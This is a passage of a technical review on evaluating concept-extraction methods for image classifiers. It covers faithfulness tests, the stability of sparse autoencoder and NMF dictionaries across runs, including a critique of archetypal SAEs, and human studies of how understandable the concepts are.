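Bhusal and colleagues support their method with Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total absolute difference between p and q to √(2 KL). In the example, the limit is 0.62 and the actual difference is 0.60. But the inequality holds equally for CRAFT or any other method. Applying it also requires measuring the divergence between p and q, and an analyst who has both can compare them directly. The inequality gives no assurance about new images.

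λ needs tuning for each dataset. On ImageNet and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes), a value of 10⁻⁵ clearly improved the insertion and deletion scores, while values of 10³ or more made them much worse. On CelebA, a set of portraits that the researchers divided into only four classes, the scores kept improving up to about 10⁵.

For the CelebA class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept shows hair, ICE's shows the forehead, and FACE's shows facial features. The researchers conclude that the model relies on facial features. That may be true, since gray hair is more common with older faces. But agreement with the model's predictions can't establish it, because a different set of concepts could give the same predictions. Covering the hair and then the face in the same portraits would be a more direct test.

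### A new classifier built on the concepts

Schrodi and colleagues train a new classifier that uses only the discovered concepts, which they call an Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Model (UCBM). It works in three steps:

1. Extract concept vectors with NMF and compute the similarity between an image's activations and each vector.
2. Subtract a learned threshold from each similarity and set negative results to zero, so that only the clearly present concepts remain.
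3. Compute the class scores as a weighted sum of the remaining concepts, with most weights close to zero.

| Dataset | Original model | UCBM | UCBM without step 2 | Concepts used per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.03% | 79.60% | 21 of 3,000 |
| CUB (bird species) | 76.7% | 74.58% | 74.64% | 81 of 200 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 53.69% | 50.86% | 51.90% | 51 of 1,825 |

The losses are small, so the concepts retain most of the information needed for the task. About 21 concepts per ImageNet image are also far more manageable than all 3,000. An earlier method that starts from a predefined list of concepts scored 78.09% on ImageNet, slightly below UCBM.

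We can infer less about the original model from these figures, because the new classifier was trained on the correct labels, not on the original's predictions. The two ImageNet accuracies guarantee only that both models are right on about 60% of the images. The models probably agree much more often than that, but measuring their agreement would require comparing their predictions directly.

The weights in UCBM's classifier may not match how much the original model relies on each concept. Schrodi and colleagues found that their sparse classifier relied too heavily on single concepts, so they randomly switched concepts off during training to make it use more of them. This changes which concepts UCBM uses but leaves the original network the same. The weights are therefore a reliable explanation of UCBM when it is deployed in place of the original model, but only a hint about how the original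 works.

### Objects hidden in collages

Researchers who construct the images themselves know which concepts a good method should find. For the 2025 paper on archetypal SAEs, Fel and colleagues made twelve datasets of 2,000 collages, with four objects in each collage, and averaged the model's activations over each image. They measured a method's accuracy by how well its best concept for each object predicted whether the object was present. This is the test on which semi-NMF slightly outscored the TopK SAE.

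The relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE), whose concept vectors must stay near weighted averages of real activations, reached an average accuracy of 0.94 to 0.96 on four vision models. The version without the relaxation scored slightly higher. The other methods, including PCA, k-means, semi-NMF and ordinary SAEs, scored between 0.76 and 0.84.

Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 equally common objects and 80% of the time with 20. If the twelve sets were spread evenly over that range, the average would be about 71%. The other methods are therefore only modestly better than always answering "absent", while RA-SAE removes most of the remaining error.

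K-means is unlikely to do well in this test because it can use only one concept to describe an image of four objects. It is less clear why RA-SAE succeeds. Convex NMF also builds its concept vectors from weighted averages of the data, but it scored only about 0.76. Restricting the vectors in this way therefore can't be the whole explanation, and combining the restriction with an SAE's encoder or training must matter.

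The test also measures the codes rather than the concept vectors. A code can reliably indicate that a ruby is present even if its vector mixes ruby and emerald. Every method here also received the correct number of concepts, which an analyst with real photographs wouldn't know.

### Concepts that match class directions

In the same paper, Fel and colleagues compare the dictionary with the weights of the classifier's last layer. For each class, they find the highest cosine similarity between the class's weight vector and any concept vector, then average these values over all classes. An average of 1 would mean that the dictionary contains the direction of every class's weight vector.

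| Model | TopK SAE, 512 concepts | TopK SAE, 32,000 | RA-SAE, 512 concepts | RA-SAE, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The RA-SAE figures are for the loosest restriction the researchers tried. RA-SAE usually scores much higher than the TopK SAE, but it scores lower on ConvNeXt with 512 concepts. For comparison, the best of 32,000 random directions in ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09, so both SAEs find something related to the classes.

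But a concept doesn't have to match a class. Wheels help to identify police vans, tractors and bicycles, so a good wheel concept should point only partly towards each class's weight vector. In the toy example, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) account exactly for the class scores of all six patches in the matrix, yet their cosines with the class weights (1, 1, 0) are 0.63 and 0.5. A dictionary that contained the weight vector itself would score 1, but its explanation would be circular: the image is classified as a police van because the "police van" concept is present. A very low score may mean that the dictionary misses what the classifier uses, but a high score may only mean that it contains class detectors instead of parts.

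### Planted shapes and planted importance

Collages show which objects are present but not which ones a classifier needs, so Yeh and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which only five of the planted shapes determine the class. Their method recovered these five. For example, the image pieces closest to one concept all contained a cross. People also agreed more often about this method's concepts than about those of the other methods.

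Other methods have separated shapes less cleanly. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) also uses synthetic shapes, to test a model that learns its concepts during training. The concepts covered the shapes, but a single concept usually covered several. Such a concept can support accurate predictions even though its example patches show a mixture of shapes. This is a reason to measure purity, the extent to which a concept responds to a single shape, separately from whether the concepts cover every shape.

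Finding a planted pattern also doesn't guarantee a correct importance score. *CENDRe* (2026) tested this on time series with an adapted version of ECLAD, the pixel-clustering method. On nine datasets with planted local patterns, the adapted ECLAD matched the patterns' locations best, with an average score of 0.741. But it came last on how well the concepts followed each moment's importance to the model, scoring 0.556 against 0.858 for the best method. ECLAD's regions were broad, so they covered the planted pattern along with moments that mattered little. These results may not carry over to images, though a mask that is too broad would cause the same problem there.

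In real applications, analysts can often compare the extracted concepts only with expert opinion. Posada-Moreno and colleagues applied ECLAD to networks that inspect textiles, carbon-fibre parts and solar modules, and found that its concepts matched the visual cues a human expert would use. If the concepts are accurate, this match suggests that the networks use sensible cues. But it is weak evidence that the concepts are accurate, because if a network had learned to recognise the lighting of the defective samples, an accurate method would report a concept no expert would expect.

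An analyst can test for this by planting such a shortcut. For example, they could add a small mark to most training images of one class, train the network, and confirm that its accuracy drops on unmarked images. A suitable extraction method should then find the mark and rank it highly. A method that passes this test might still miss a subtler shortcut, such as a slight difference in lighting, which has no outline and may not correspond to a single direction in the activations.

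## Testing whether a second run finds the same concepts

A dictionary can reproduce a model's predictions even when some of its concepts depend on chance. Suppose two analysts extract concepts from the same classifier with the same method. One finds separate concepts for wheels and lettering, while the other finds one concept that mixes wheels with asphalt and another that mixes lettering with white paint. If both dictionaries preserve the predictions, the analysts can't use faithfulness checks to choose between them. Repeating the extraction at least shows an analyst that the method can produce different dictionaries.

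### Where the differences come from

K-means, NMF and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually start from a random dictionary, which can change the result. For example, k-means grouped the toy patches differently from two different starts. The order of the training batches also affects SAEs. PCA doesn't depend on a random start, because a given matrix nearly always has one solution, apart from the signs of the vectors.

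A different sample of photographs can change the results of any method, including PCA. A pattern that occurs in one in 25 photographs may appear twice in one sample of 50 and not at all in the next.

The remaining cause is that several dictionaries may fit the same matrix equally well, in which case the random start determines which one the analyst gets. Comparing the reconstruction errors of two runs helps to distinguish this from a solver that got stuck. The analyst can discard a run with a clearly larger error, but a better solver won't help if the errors are the same and the dictionaries still differ.

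### Two dictionaries that fit exactly

If the toy matrix had only patches e = (2, 1, 2) and f = (2, 2, 3), NMF could return either {(2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1)} or {e, f}, since both dictionaries rebuild the patches exactly. Infinitely many other dictionaries also rebuild them exactly, such as {(4, 1, 3), (0, 1, 1)}.

With class weights (1, 1, 0), patch e scores 3 and patch f scores 4. The two dictionaries explain these scores differently:

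| Dictionary | Contributions to e's score | Contributions to f's score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| e and f | 3 and 0 | 0 and 4 |

According to the first dictionary, the patches contain the same two concepts in different proportions. According to the second, they have nothing in common.

More photographs can make the solution unique, but only if some of them show the patterns separately, as patches a and c do.

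An extra condition can also make the solution unique without making it correct. If each patch may use only one concept, {e, f} is the only dictionary that fits, apart from the lengths of its vectors. Every run would then return this dictionary, even though both its concepts are mixtures of the patterns in a and c.

SAEs usually have more concepts than channels, which leaves even more freedom in the choice of concepts. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, states that infinitely many such dictionaries can achieve the same reconstruction and sparsity. In its SAEs trained from different random starts, matched concepts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35.

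*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed share of the data approaches the same concept vectors as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same concept vectors, and this assumption fails for patches e and f.

Their experiments also show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the same concepts as another SAE. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model, and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million training tokens, an SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its concepts had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

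### The matching score

The order of the concepts in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the third concept of one run may correspond to the seventeenth of another. The analyst therefore has to pair the concepts before comparing them. The matching score is the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing:

score(D, D′) = max over pairings π of (1/K) Σ cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))

K is the number of concepts, and π(i) is the concept in the second dictionary paired with concept i. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility. A score of 1 means every concept vector has an exact counterpart.

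The two dictionaries for e and f have the following cosines:

| | e | f |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 0.894 | 0.759 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.707 | 0.857 |

The best pairing matches (2, 0, 1) with e and (0, 1, 1) with f. The explanations are quite different, even though this pairing's average of 0.876 looks like close agreement.

The score of 0.876 is high partly because none of these vectors has a negative entry, so no cosine can be below zero. Even two long vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. A useful comparison is the average score for a wrong pairing, which is 0.733 here, so 0.876 is less impressive than it seems.

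### An average of 0.5

Fel and colleagues, in their paper on archetypal SAEs, report scores of around 0.5 for TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2. They interpret this, as a first approximation, as half the concepts remaining and the other half being new ones at right angles to the old. Their blog post, *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), says without this qualification that retraining replaces "almost half of the learned concepts" with completely different ones.

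The average cosine between matched concepts doesn't show how many concepts survived the second run. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest have a cosine of 0, so half the concepts survived. It could also mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees, so no concept survived intact. If a concept counts as surviving when its match has a cosine of at least 0.7, and no cosines are negative, then with an average of 0.5 the share of survivors could be anywhere from 0% to 71%.

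The paper's examples also show that some concepts match more closely across runs than others. For the class "rabbit", the second most important concept of one SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with its counterpart in another run, so the two were related but not the same. The best-matched pair of concepts from two TopK SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.993.

Counting how often each concept reappears across runs is more informative. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each concept in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a vector whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a concept reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few concepts were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group reappeared in almost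 none.

The unstable concepts were active less often than the stable ones. Removing them also did far less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable concepts as stable ones.

The unstable concepts from different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space, but each run divided that region differently. The two toy dictionaries likewise have different concept vectors, but both sets span the same plane. An analyst may be able to report the plane as a finding here, but not the individual vectors.

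*Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports similar evidence from SigLIP2, a model of images and text. It compares five SAEs trained on SigLIP2 from different random starts, with 4,096 concepts each. The most heavily used concepts matched almost perfectly across runs, while the little-used ones were unstable.

This is reassuring for someone who wants to know what a model mostly relies on, but less so for someone looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut such as a watermark in a few training images would probably produce a rarely used concept.

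The share of stable concepts varies a lot between settings. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 concepts for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. For the image classifier DenseNet-121, *FaCT* (2025) reports matching scores of 0.76 at an earlier layer and 0.70 at a late one, even though the SAEs it compares allowed different numbers of active concepts. These studies differ in dictionary size, training data and layer, so they don't give a typical figure for vision models.

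Gerasimov and colleagues also used the stable concepts to initialize a new SAE. They pooled the concepts from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

### K-means, PCA and NMF on different images

Earlier extraction methods look more stable, though researchers tested them differently. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from separate subsets of 1,000 images and matched the results. They did this for ten ImageNet classes at the last layer of three classifiers. Lower numbers mean closer agreement:

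| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

If these figures are one minus the average cosine, as the description suggests, the matching score for NMF was between 0.83 and 0.86.

PCA can do poorly on this test even though it has no random start, because when two directions account for almost the same amount of variation, a small change in the images can rotate both of them. The sign of each vector is also arbitrary, so the analyst has to ignore signs when matching PCA concepts, or two vectors for the same concept may count as opposites.

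K-means may well be the most stable of the three methods, but its lead in the table probably overstates the difference. All its centres for one class lie fairly close to that class's average activations, so even mismatched centres have a high cosine, whereas mismatched PCA vectors from the same run have a cosine of exactly zero. This closeness gives k-means an advantage that has little to do with finding the right concepts.

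These figures measure the effect of changing the images. Most studies of SAEs instead keep the images the same and measure how much the result depends on the random start.

In 2023, Mikriukov and colleagues studied the stability of another kind of concept vector, obtained by training a linear classifier to recognise a concept from activations. The example patches for each concept were either labelled by people or found with ICE. They repeated the training 15 times for each concept and compared the resulting vectors. They didn't repeat the ICE factorization, so the study tests only how well a concept vector can be recovered from given examples.

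The vectors from different runs agreed much better when the researchers first averaged the activations over all positions, leaving one number per channel. In the object detector YOLOv5, the average cosine between runs was 0.86 to 0.98 for these short vectors, depending on the layer, and 0.35 to 0.71 for vectors with a separate number for every channel and position. The long vectors have many more numbers to estimate from the same 80 training examples. ICE and CRAFT already use one number per channel, so the warning applies mainly to analysts who flatten the whole activation grid into one row.

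Mikriukov and colleagues also tried averaging over the channels, which leaves one number per position. In the last ResNet50 layer they tested, these vectors had an average cosine of 0.976, higher than either of the other kinds. But they distinguished the concepts poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.42, compared with 0.96 for the vectors with one number per channel. Because highly reproducible concept vectors can still classify poorly, the researchers multiply consistency by F1 score instead of reporting consistency alone.

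### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues wanted an SAE that would reconstruct activations well and also give similar dictionaries on every run. Their solution was to keep the concept vectors near real activations:

1. Run k-means on the activations of the whole dataset and keep the cluster centres, C. The paper uses 32,000 centres.
2. Build each concept vector as a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights that add up to one.
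3. Allow each vector a small shift away from this average, no longer than a limit δ.
4. Train the weights and shifts together with an ordinary SAE encoder, correcting them at each step so that they still meet the conditions.

The dictionary is therefore

D = WC + Λ

where W holds the weights and Λ the shifts. Without Λ this is an archetypal SAE, and with it a relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE). The idea is that concept vectors in an ordinary SAE can drift to places where there are no activations, and that different runs drift to different places.

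Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on DINOv2, changing only the random seed, and matched the dictionaries:

| Method | Matching score |
|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.933 |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 |
| SAE with a penalty on the codes | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 |

RA-SAE was about as stable as the two relaxed forms of NMF, and it reconstructed the activations about as well as a TopK SAE. One of those relaxed forms, Semi-NMF, doesn't require its concept vectors to stay near the data, so that restriction can't be the only way to get a high stability score.

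Without the shift, {e, f} is the only archetypal dictionary that rebuilds patches e and f exactly, as with convex NMF. Two runs would therefore find the same concepts, but these would be the mixtures e and f instead of the separate patterns.

The paper also gives a mathematical bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be, but the bound is too loose to be evidence of stability. If ε is the size of the difference between two activation matrices A and A′, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, the bound is

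‖D − D′‖ ≤ √K ε + 2√K min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

When the data is identical, ε is zero but the second term remains. For patches e and f with two concepts, the bound is 14.4. Any two archetypal dictionaries for these patches are at most 2 apart, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them.

### Runs that began with the same dictionary

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that archetypal SAEs score high because of how the runs start. In the published code, each concept vector begins as one of the k-means centres, with no shift. Two runs that use the same centres therefore begin training with identical dictionaries, although their encoders start from different random weights and their batches come in a different order.

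The TopK SAEs in the comparison had no such shared starting point, so the gap between the scores of 0.927 and 0.542 reflects both the restriction on the concept vectors and the difference in starting points.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish two properties that a single score at the end of training can't separate. Stability means that the finished dictionaries agree. Convergence across runs, which they call stabilization, means that runs with different starting dictionaries approach the same one during training. Fixing every random number guarantees perfect stability, because the second run then repeats the first exactly. Convergence is harder to achieve and is better evidence that the activations determine the concepts.

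To separate the effects of the restriction and the starting point, the researchers used the example notebook that Fel and colleagues published, which extracts concepts from DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits. They repeated the test on Pythia-160m, a small language model. The distance is one minus the matching score, so lower is better:

| SAE | Distance on DINOv2 | Distance on Pythia-160m |
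|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was much more consistent across runs than the archetypal SAE, so the archetypal restriction wasn't needed for high stability here and in fact reduced it. Brzozowski and Chung also switched off the archetypal SAE's restriction and got exactly the same results as for the ordinary SAE with the shared start. This confirms that their code works as intended, but it isn't independent evidence, because the two models are then mathematically the same.

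Their claim that final stability is simply preserved from the starting point goes too far, though. The archetypal runs on DINOv2 began at a distance of zero and ended at 0.243, so training moved them apart and removed part of the advantage they got from their shared start.

A more direct test is to start archetypal SAEs from different dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung did this only for the language model, measuring the average distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour in the other run during training. Archetypal SAEs with random starts converged, but more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, their average distance had fallen from 0.88 to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for the TopK SAEs.

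The archetypal runs may have converged more slowly partly because of how they started. If the random weights are spread over many of the 4,096 centres, each starting vector is close to the average of all the centres, which is near zero once the average activations have been subtracted. That would be a poor starting point for training. Starting each run from centres computed on different photographs would be a fairer test and closer to how people use the method.

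Studies of SAE stability also differ in what they vary between runs, which makes their results hard to compare. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose changed the random initialization but kept the batch order, while Fel and colleagues changed the batch order but kept the starting dictionary of their archetypal SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than those with a penalty on the codes, which matches the DINOv2 table, but Song and colleagues found the opposite in the settings they selected.

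### The centring problem

The second part of the critique concerns the cosine, which measures the angle between two vectors at the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin in the same direction, any two vectors near them have a high cosine, regardless of how they differ.

Patches e and f have a cosine of 0.970. Subtracting their average, (2, 1.5, 2.5), leaves (0, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. This always happens with only two patches, but it shows how much of the original cosine came from what the patches share.

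On DINOv2, Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine similarity of 0.298 between different k-means centres. Subtracting the average activations reduced this to −0.001. Concept vectors that stay near the centres therefore appear more alike than they should. Fel and colleagues report standardizing the activations, which would have removed this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library.

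This alone doesn't explain the score of 0.927. Suppose every concept vector has a shared component that accounts for 0.298 of its squared length. Two vectors with a cosine of c after centring then have a cosine of 0.298 + 0.702c before it, so a score of 0.927 before centring would correspond to about 0.90 after it, still far above the TopK SAE's 0.542. Brzozowski and Chung also say their main conclusion doesn't depend on centring, and they centred the activations in all the experiments in their table.

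### What the critique leaves open

The vision experiment used only photographs of rabbits. Its SAEs explained between 54% and 57% of the variance, compared with about 89% in the original experiments on all of ImageNet. Brzozowski and Chung used only the notebook's settings, and they acknowledge that other settings or longer training could change the ranking of the methods. They also audited only the public code, so they can't tell how Fel and colleagues prepared the data for every experiment in the paper.

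The language-model results also depend on training details. Archetypal SAEs with a shared start stayed at a distance of almost zero in the curves but ended at 0.170 in the table. The two experiments used different texts and training lengths. The distance measure used for the curves also lets several concepts share a nearest neighbour, which can only make the distance smaller.

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their score of 0.927 isn't evidence that independent runs of an archetypal SAE find the same concepts, because the runs shared a starting point. Whether runs with different starts would find the same concepts in a vision model remains untested. The objection applies less directly to RA-SAE's good results on collages and class directions, since those tests don't compare runs, but an ordinary SAE that starts from k-means centres would be a useful control there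 too.

Starting from the same centres is still useful. If an analyst publishes them, other people can obtain nearly the same dictionary and check claims about particular concepts. However, that dictionary is one possible description of the model, and different starting centres might lead to another.

### Whether matched concepts do the same thing

Even a high cosine between two concept vectors doesn't guarantee that the concepts are interchangeable, because they may be active on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests this by removing a concept found in one run, then removing its match from another run instead, and comparing how the model's output changes. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

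error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25.

We apply this test to the class scores of patches e and f. Removing (2, 0, 1) lowers both scores by 2. Removing its match, e, lowers patch e's score by 3 and leaves patch f's unchanged. The error is (1 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.625, so the pair fails despite its cosine of 0.894. The other pair also fails, with an error of 1.

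Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP, and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained concepts, so the method can detect real agreement. The amount of agreement depends heavily on the model, layer and dictionary size.

Running the rest of the model for every pair takes a lot of computation, so Li also looked for simpler ways to predict the result. One rule requires a cosine of at least 0.96 between the concept vectors and at least 0.71 between the encoder's weights for the two concepts. It was wrong for at most 3.4% of the pairs in any setting. The 0.96 threshold is far stricter than the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues use to decide whether a concept has reappeared.

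A second rule compares what the two concepts add to the activations at the chosen layer. For concept vectors of length one, the error there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the concept vectors, ρ is the cosine between their codes across all patches, and r is the size of the second concept's codes relative to the first's. If two vectors are identical and their codes are equally large, but the codes have a cosine of only 0.8, the error is 0.4 and the rule predicts a failure. It was wrong for at most 1.3% of the pairs. Li added it after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation on other models, but it takes little extra work and catches a problem that the matching score misses.

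Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images. More data might raise the pass rates, just as it raised the share of matched concepts in the language models that Ghosh and colleagues studied.

### A test protocol

The following procedure works for both NMF and SAEs. An analyst with a single class and a small dictionary can easily do more runs than it requires.

1. Run the extraction at least five times on the same images, with a new random start each time. For an SAE, change the batch order too. If the method starts from k-means centres, compute new ones for every run. Then repeat the extraction on different photographs, keeping all patches from one photograph in the same sample.
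2. Save the dictionary at the start of each run and at regular intervals. The distance between runs should begin high and fall. If it begins at zero, the runs can't show convergence.
3. Compare the final errors and discard any run that clearly got stuck at a worse solution.
4. Match the concepts one to one. For SAEs, subtract the average activations before training. NMF needs non-negative activations, so compare its matching score with the average cosine of deliberately mismatched pairs instead.
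5. Report the mean and median cosine and the share of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, as *PhysSAE* does.
6. For each concept in the explanation, count how many of the other runs contain it. With five runs, a concept that has an even chance of reappearing will still turn up in all four others about 6% of the time, so do more runs if a conclusion depends on one concept.
7. On images that none of the runs used, remove each important concept and then its match, and compare the changes in the class scores. If a pair fails, check whether several concepts from the other run together have the same effect, since one run may have split what another kept whole.
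8. Repeat the importance scoring for every run and see whether the answer to the original question changes. Name only the concepts that reappear and have similar effects. Look through the example patches of the others before dropping them, in case a rare shortcut is among them.

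## Testing whether people understand the concepts

A concept can reappear in every run and help account for the model's predictions but still mean nothing to people. Researchers test for this by showing people the concepts, but their studies measure three different things: whether a concept's example patches look alike, whether different people give the concept the same name, and whether seeing it helps them predict the model's output. Doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. For example, people would probably find ACE's asphalt segments from police van images alike and call them "asphalt", but this wouldn't help them predict the classifier's output, because asphalt wasn't important for the class.

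### Finding the odd patch out

Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which image was conceptually different from the rest. Each person answered 15 questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about hand-labelled concepts. Participants identified the odd image in 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled ones, compared with 17% for guessing. ACE's lead amounts to 0.3 of a question per person, and both scores are too close to 100% for the test to show whether its concepts are more coherent than the hand-labelled ones.

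In a second study, 30 people chose the more meaningful of two sets, one with four segments of a concept and the other with four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept's set 95.6% of the time. This is an easy comparison, since a method that only sorted segments by colour might also beat a random set.

Fel and colleagues used the odd-one-out test to check whether breaking a CRAFT concept down at an earlier layer gives more coherent sub-concepts. Participants saw five crops, one from a different concept of the same class. Each person answered 15 questions about concepts and 15 about sub-concepts.

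| Participants | Concepts | Sub-concepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 machine-learning experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| 37 laypeople | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if sub-concepts were no easier. The improvement was 5.9 percentage points for laypeople and 4.6 for experts. Only the first is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the two are too close to conclude that sub-concepts help laypeople more. Together they suggest a small benefit, less than one extra correct answer in 15.

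CRAFT's rates are much lower than ACE's 99%, but the two studies can't be compared directly. Guessing doesn't explain the gap, because a random guess is slightly more likely to be right with CRAFT's five images than with ACE's six. The choice of the odd image probably matters much more. Among pictures of a van's wheels, a patch of sky is easier to spot than a headlamp from the same van. Fel and colleagues always took the odd crop from the same class, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues don't describe how they chose theirs. The studies also used different networks, participants and kinds of patch. CRAFT's parent concepts may also have been unusually hard, since the method breaks down concepts that are difficult to understand.

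Fel and colleagues also showed people a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which group suited it better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76% of the time and laypeople 75%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a narrower group that contains the crop will usually resemble it more. If we split a "dog's ear" concept into brown ears and black ears, people would put a brown ear with the brown ones, but the split might tell them nothing useful about the model. Comparing the sub-concepts with an arbitrary split by colour would have shown how much of the preference comes from narrowness alone.

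### Matching a region to its concept

Zhang and colleagues used a harder test to compare ways of extracting concepts in ICE. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. The researchers randomly assigned 157 online workers to nine groups, so each method was tested on about 17 people per network and dataset. The table gives the share of correct matches, with participants' average confidence in brackets.

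| Method | ResNet50, ImageNet | Inception-V3, ImageNet | ResNet50, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 74% (78%) | 63% (69%) | 81% (80%) |
| K-means | 66% (76%) | 45% (75%) | 79% (75%) |
| PCA | 38% (78%) | 40% (76%) | 57% (61%) |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. K-means also beat PCA in the two ResNet50 settings. For Inception-V3, the difference between k-means and PCA could easily be due to chance, so the researchers' summary that k-means beat PCA doesn't hold there.

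Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them can be misleading. On ImageNet with ResNet50, people who saw PCA concepts were as confident as people who saw NMF concepts but answered correctly about half as often. Ratings of satisfaction and understanding also hardly differed between methods.

Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. This raises the averages of the worst methods. If everyone in a group guessed on all 15 questions, about 40% would get fewer than three right and be excluded, and the rest would average 27%. The real gap between PCA and NMF may therefore be larger than the table shows.

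Grobrügge and colleagues adapted this test to compare HU-MCD, which finds concepts from segments, with ACE and MCD. Each of 41 participants answered five questions about each method. The researchers chose the five concepts offered at random from the ten most influential for the class, so they couldn't pick the clearest ones.

| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70% | 43% | 31% |
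| Concepts rated recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable and given a name of their own | 61% | 38% | 38% |

HU-MCD's lead is large. People recognised half of MCD's concepts, but they gave several concepts of the same class the same name and matched regions only somewhat better than chance. Recognising a concept isn't enough, because if three concepts all look like "dog", a reader still can't tell which one the explanation refers to.

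Participants could select up to three concepts or none, and the paper doesn't explain how multiple selections were scored. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right concept, someone who always selected three at random would score 60%. Multiple selections were allowed for all three methods, so they are unlikely to explain HU-MCD's lead, but they make the 70% result hard to compare with ICE's results.

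ACE scored 99% in its developers' own study and 43% here. The two studies used different tasks and took the ACE concepts from different networks, so the figures don't contradict each other. But they show that a single percentage for a method's understandability means little without the details of the test.

In both studies, participants predicted which concept the method had assigned to a region. Both papers call this "task prediction", but participants never predicted the classifier's output, and they could score 100% without knowing which concepts affect the class score.

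### Whether people choose the same name

In Ghorbani and colleagues' second study, participants chose the more meaningful set of segments and then described it in one word. On average, about 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

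The 56% is hard to judge because the researchers didn't collect names for the hand-labelled concepts or for random segments. It may also understate how well people understood the concepts, since two people may see the same thing but one writes "face" and the other "person". Agreement doesn't show that a name is right, either, because everyone might write "wheel" for a concept that responds to any dark, round shape.

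To avoid counting synonyms by hand, the ICE and HU-MCD studies convert each description into a word vector, a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word usually appears, and calculate the average cosine similarity between participants' descriptions. In the ICE study, participants described NMF's concepts slightly more consistently than PCA's in every setting, but the difference was statistically significant only for birds.

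Words with different meanings, such as "left" and "right", can have similar word vectors because they appear in similar contexts. As a baseline, Grobrügge and colleagues therefore also compared the names people gave to different concepts within a class. For HU-MCD, the similarity was 0.49 for the same concept and 0.28 for different concepts. For MCD, it was 0.41 and 0.38, so two people describing the same concept agreed only slightly more than two people describing different ones.

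### Predicting the classifier

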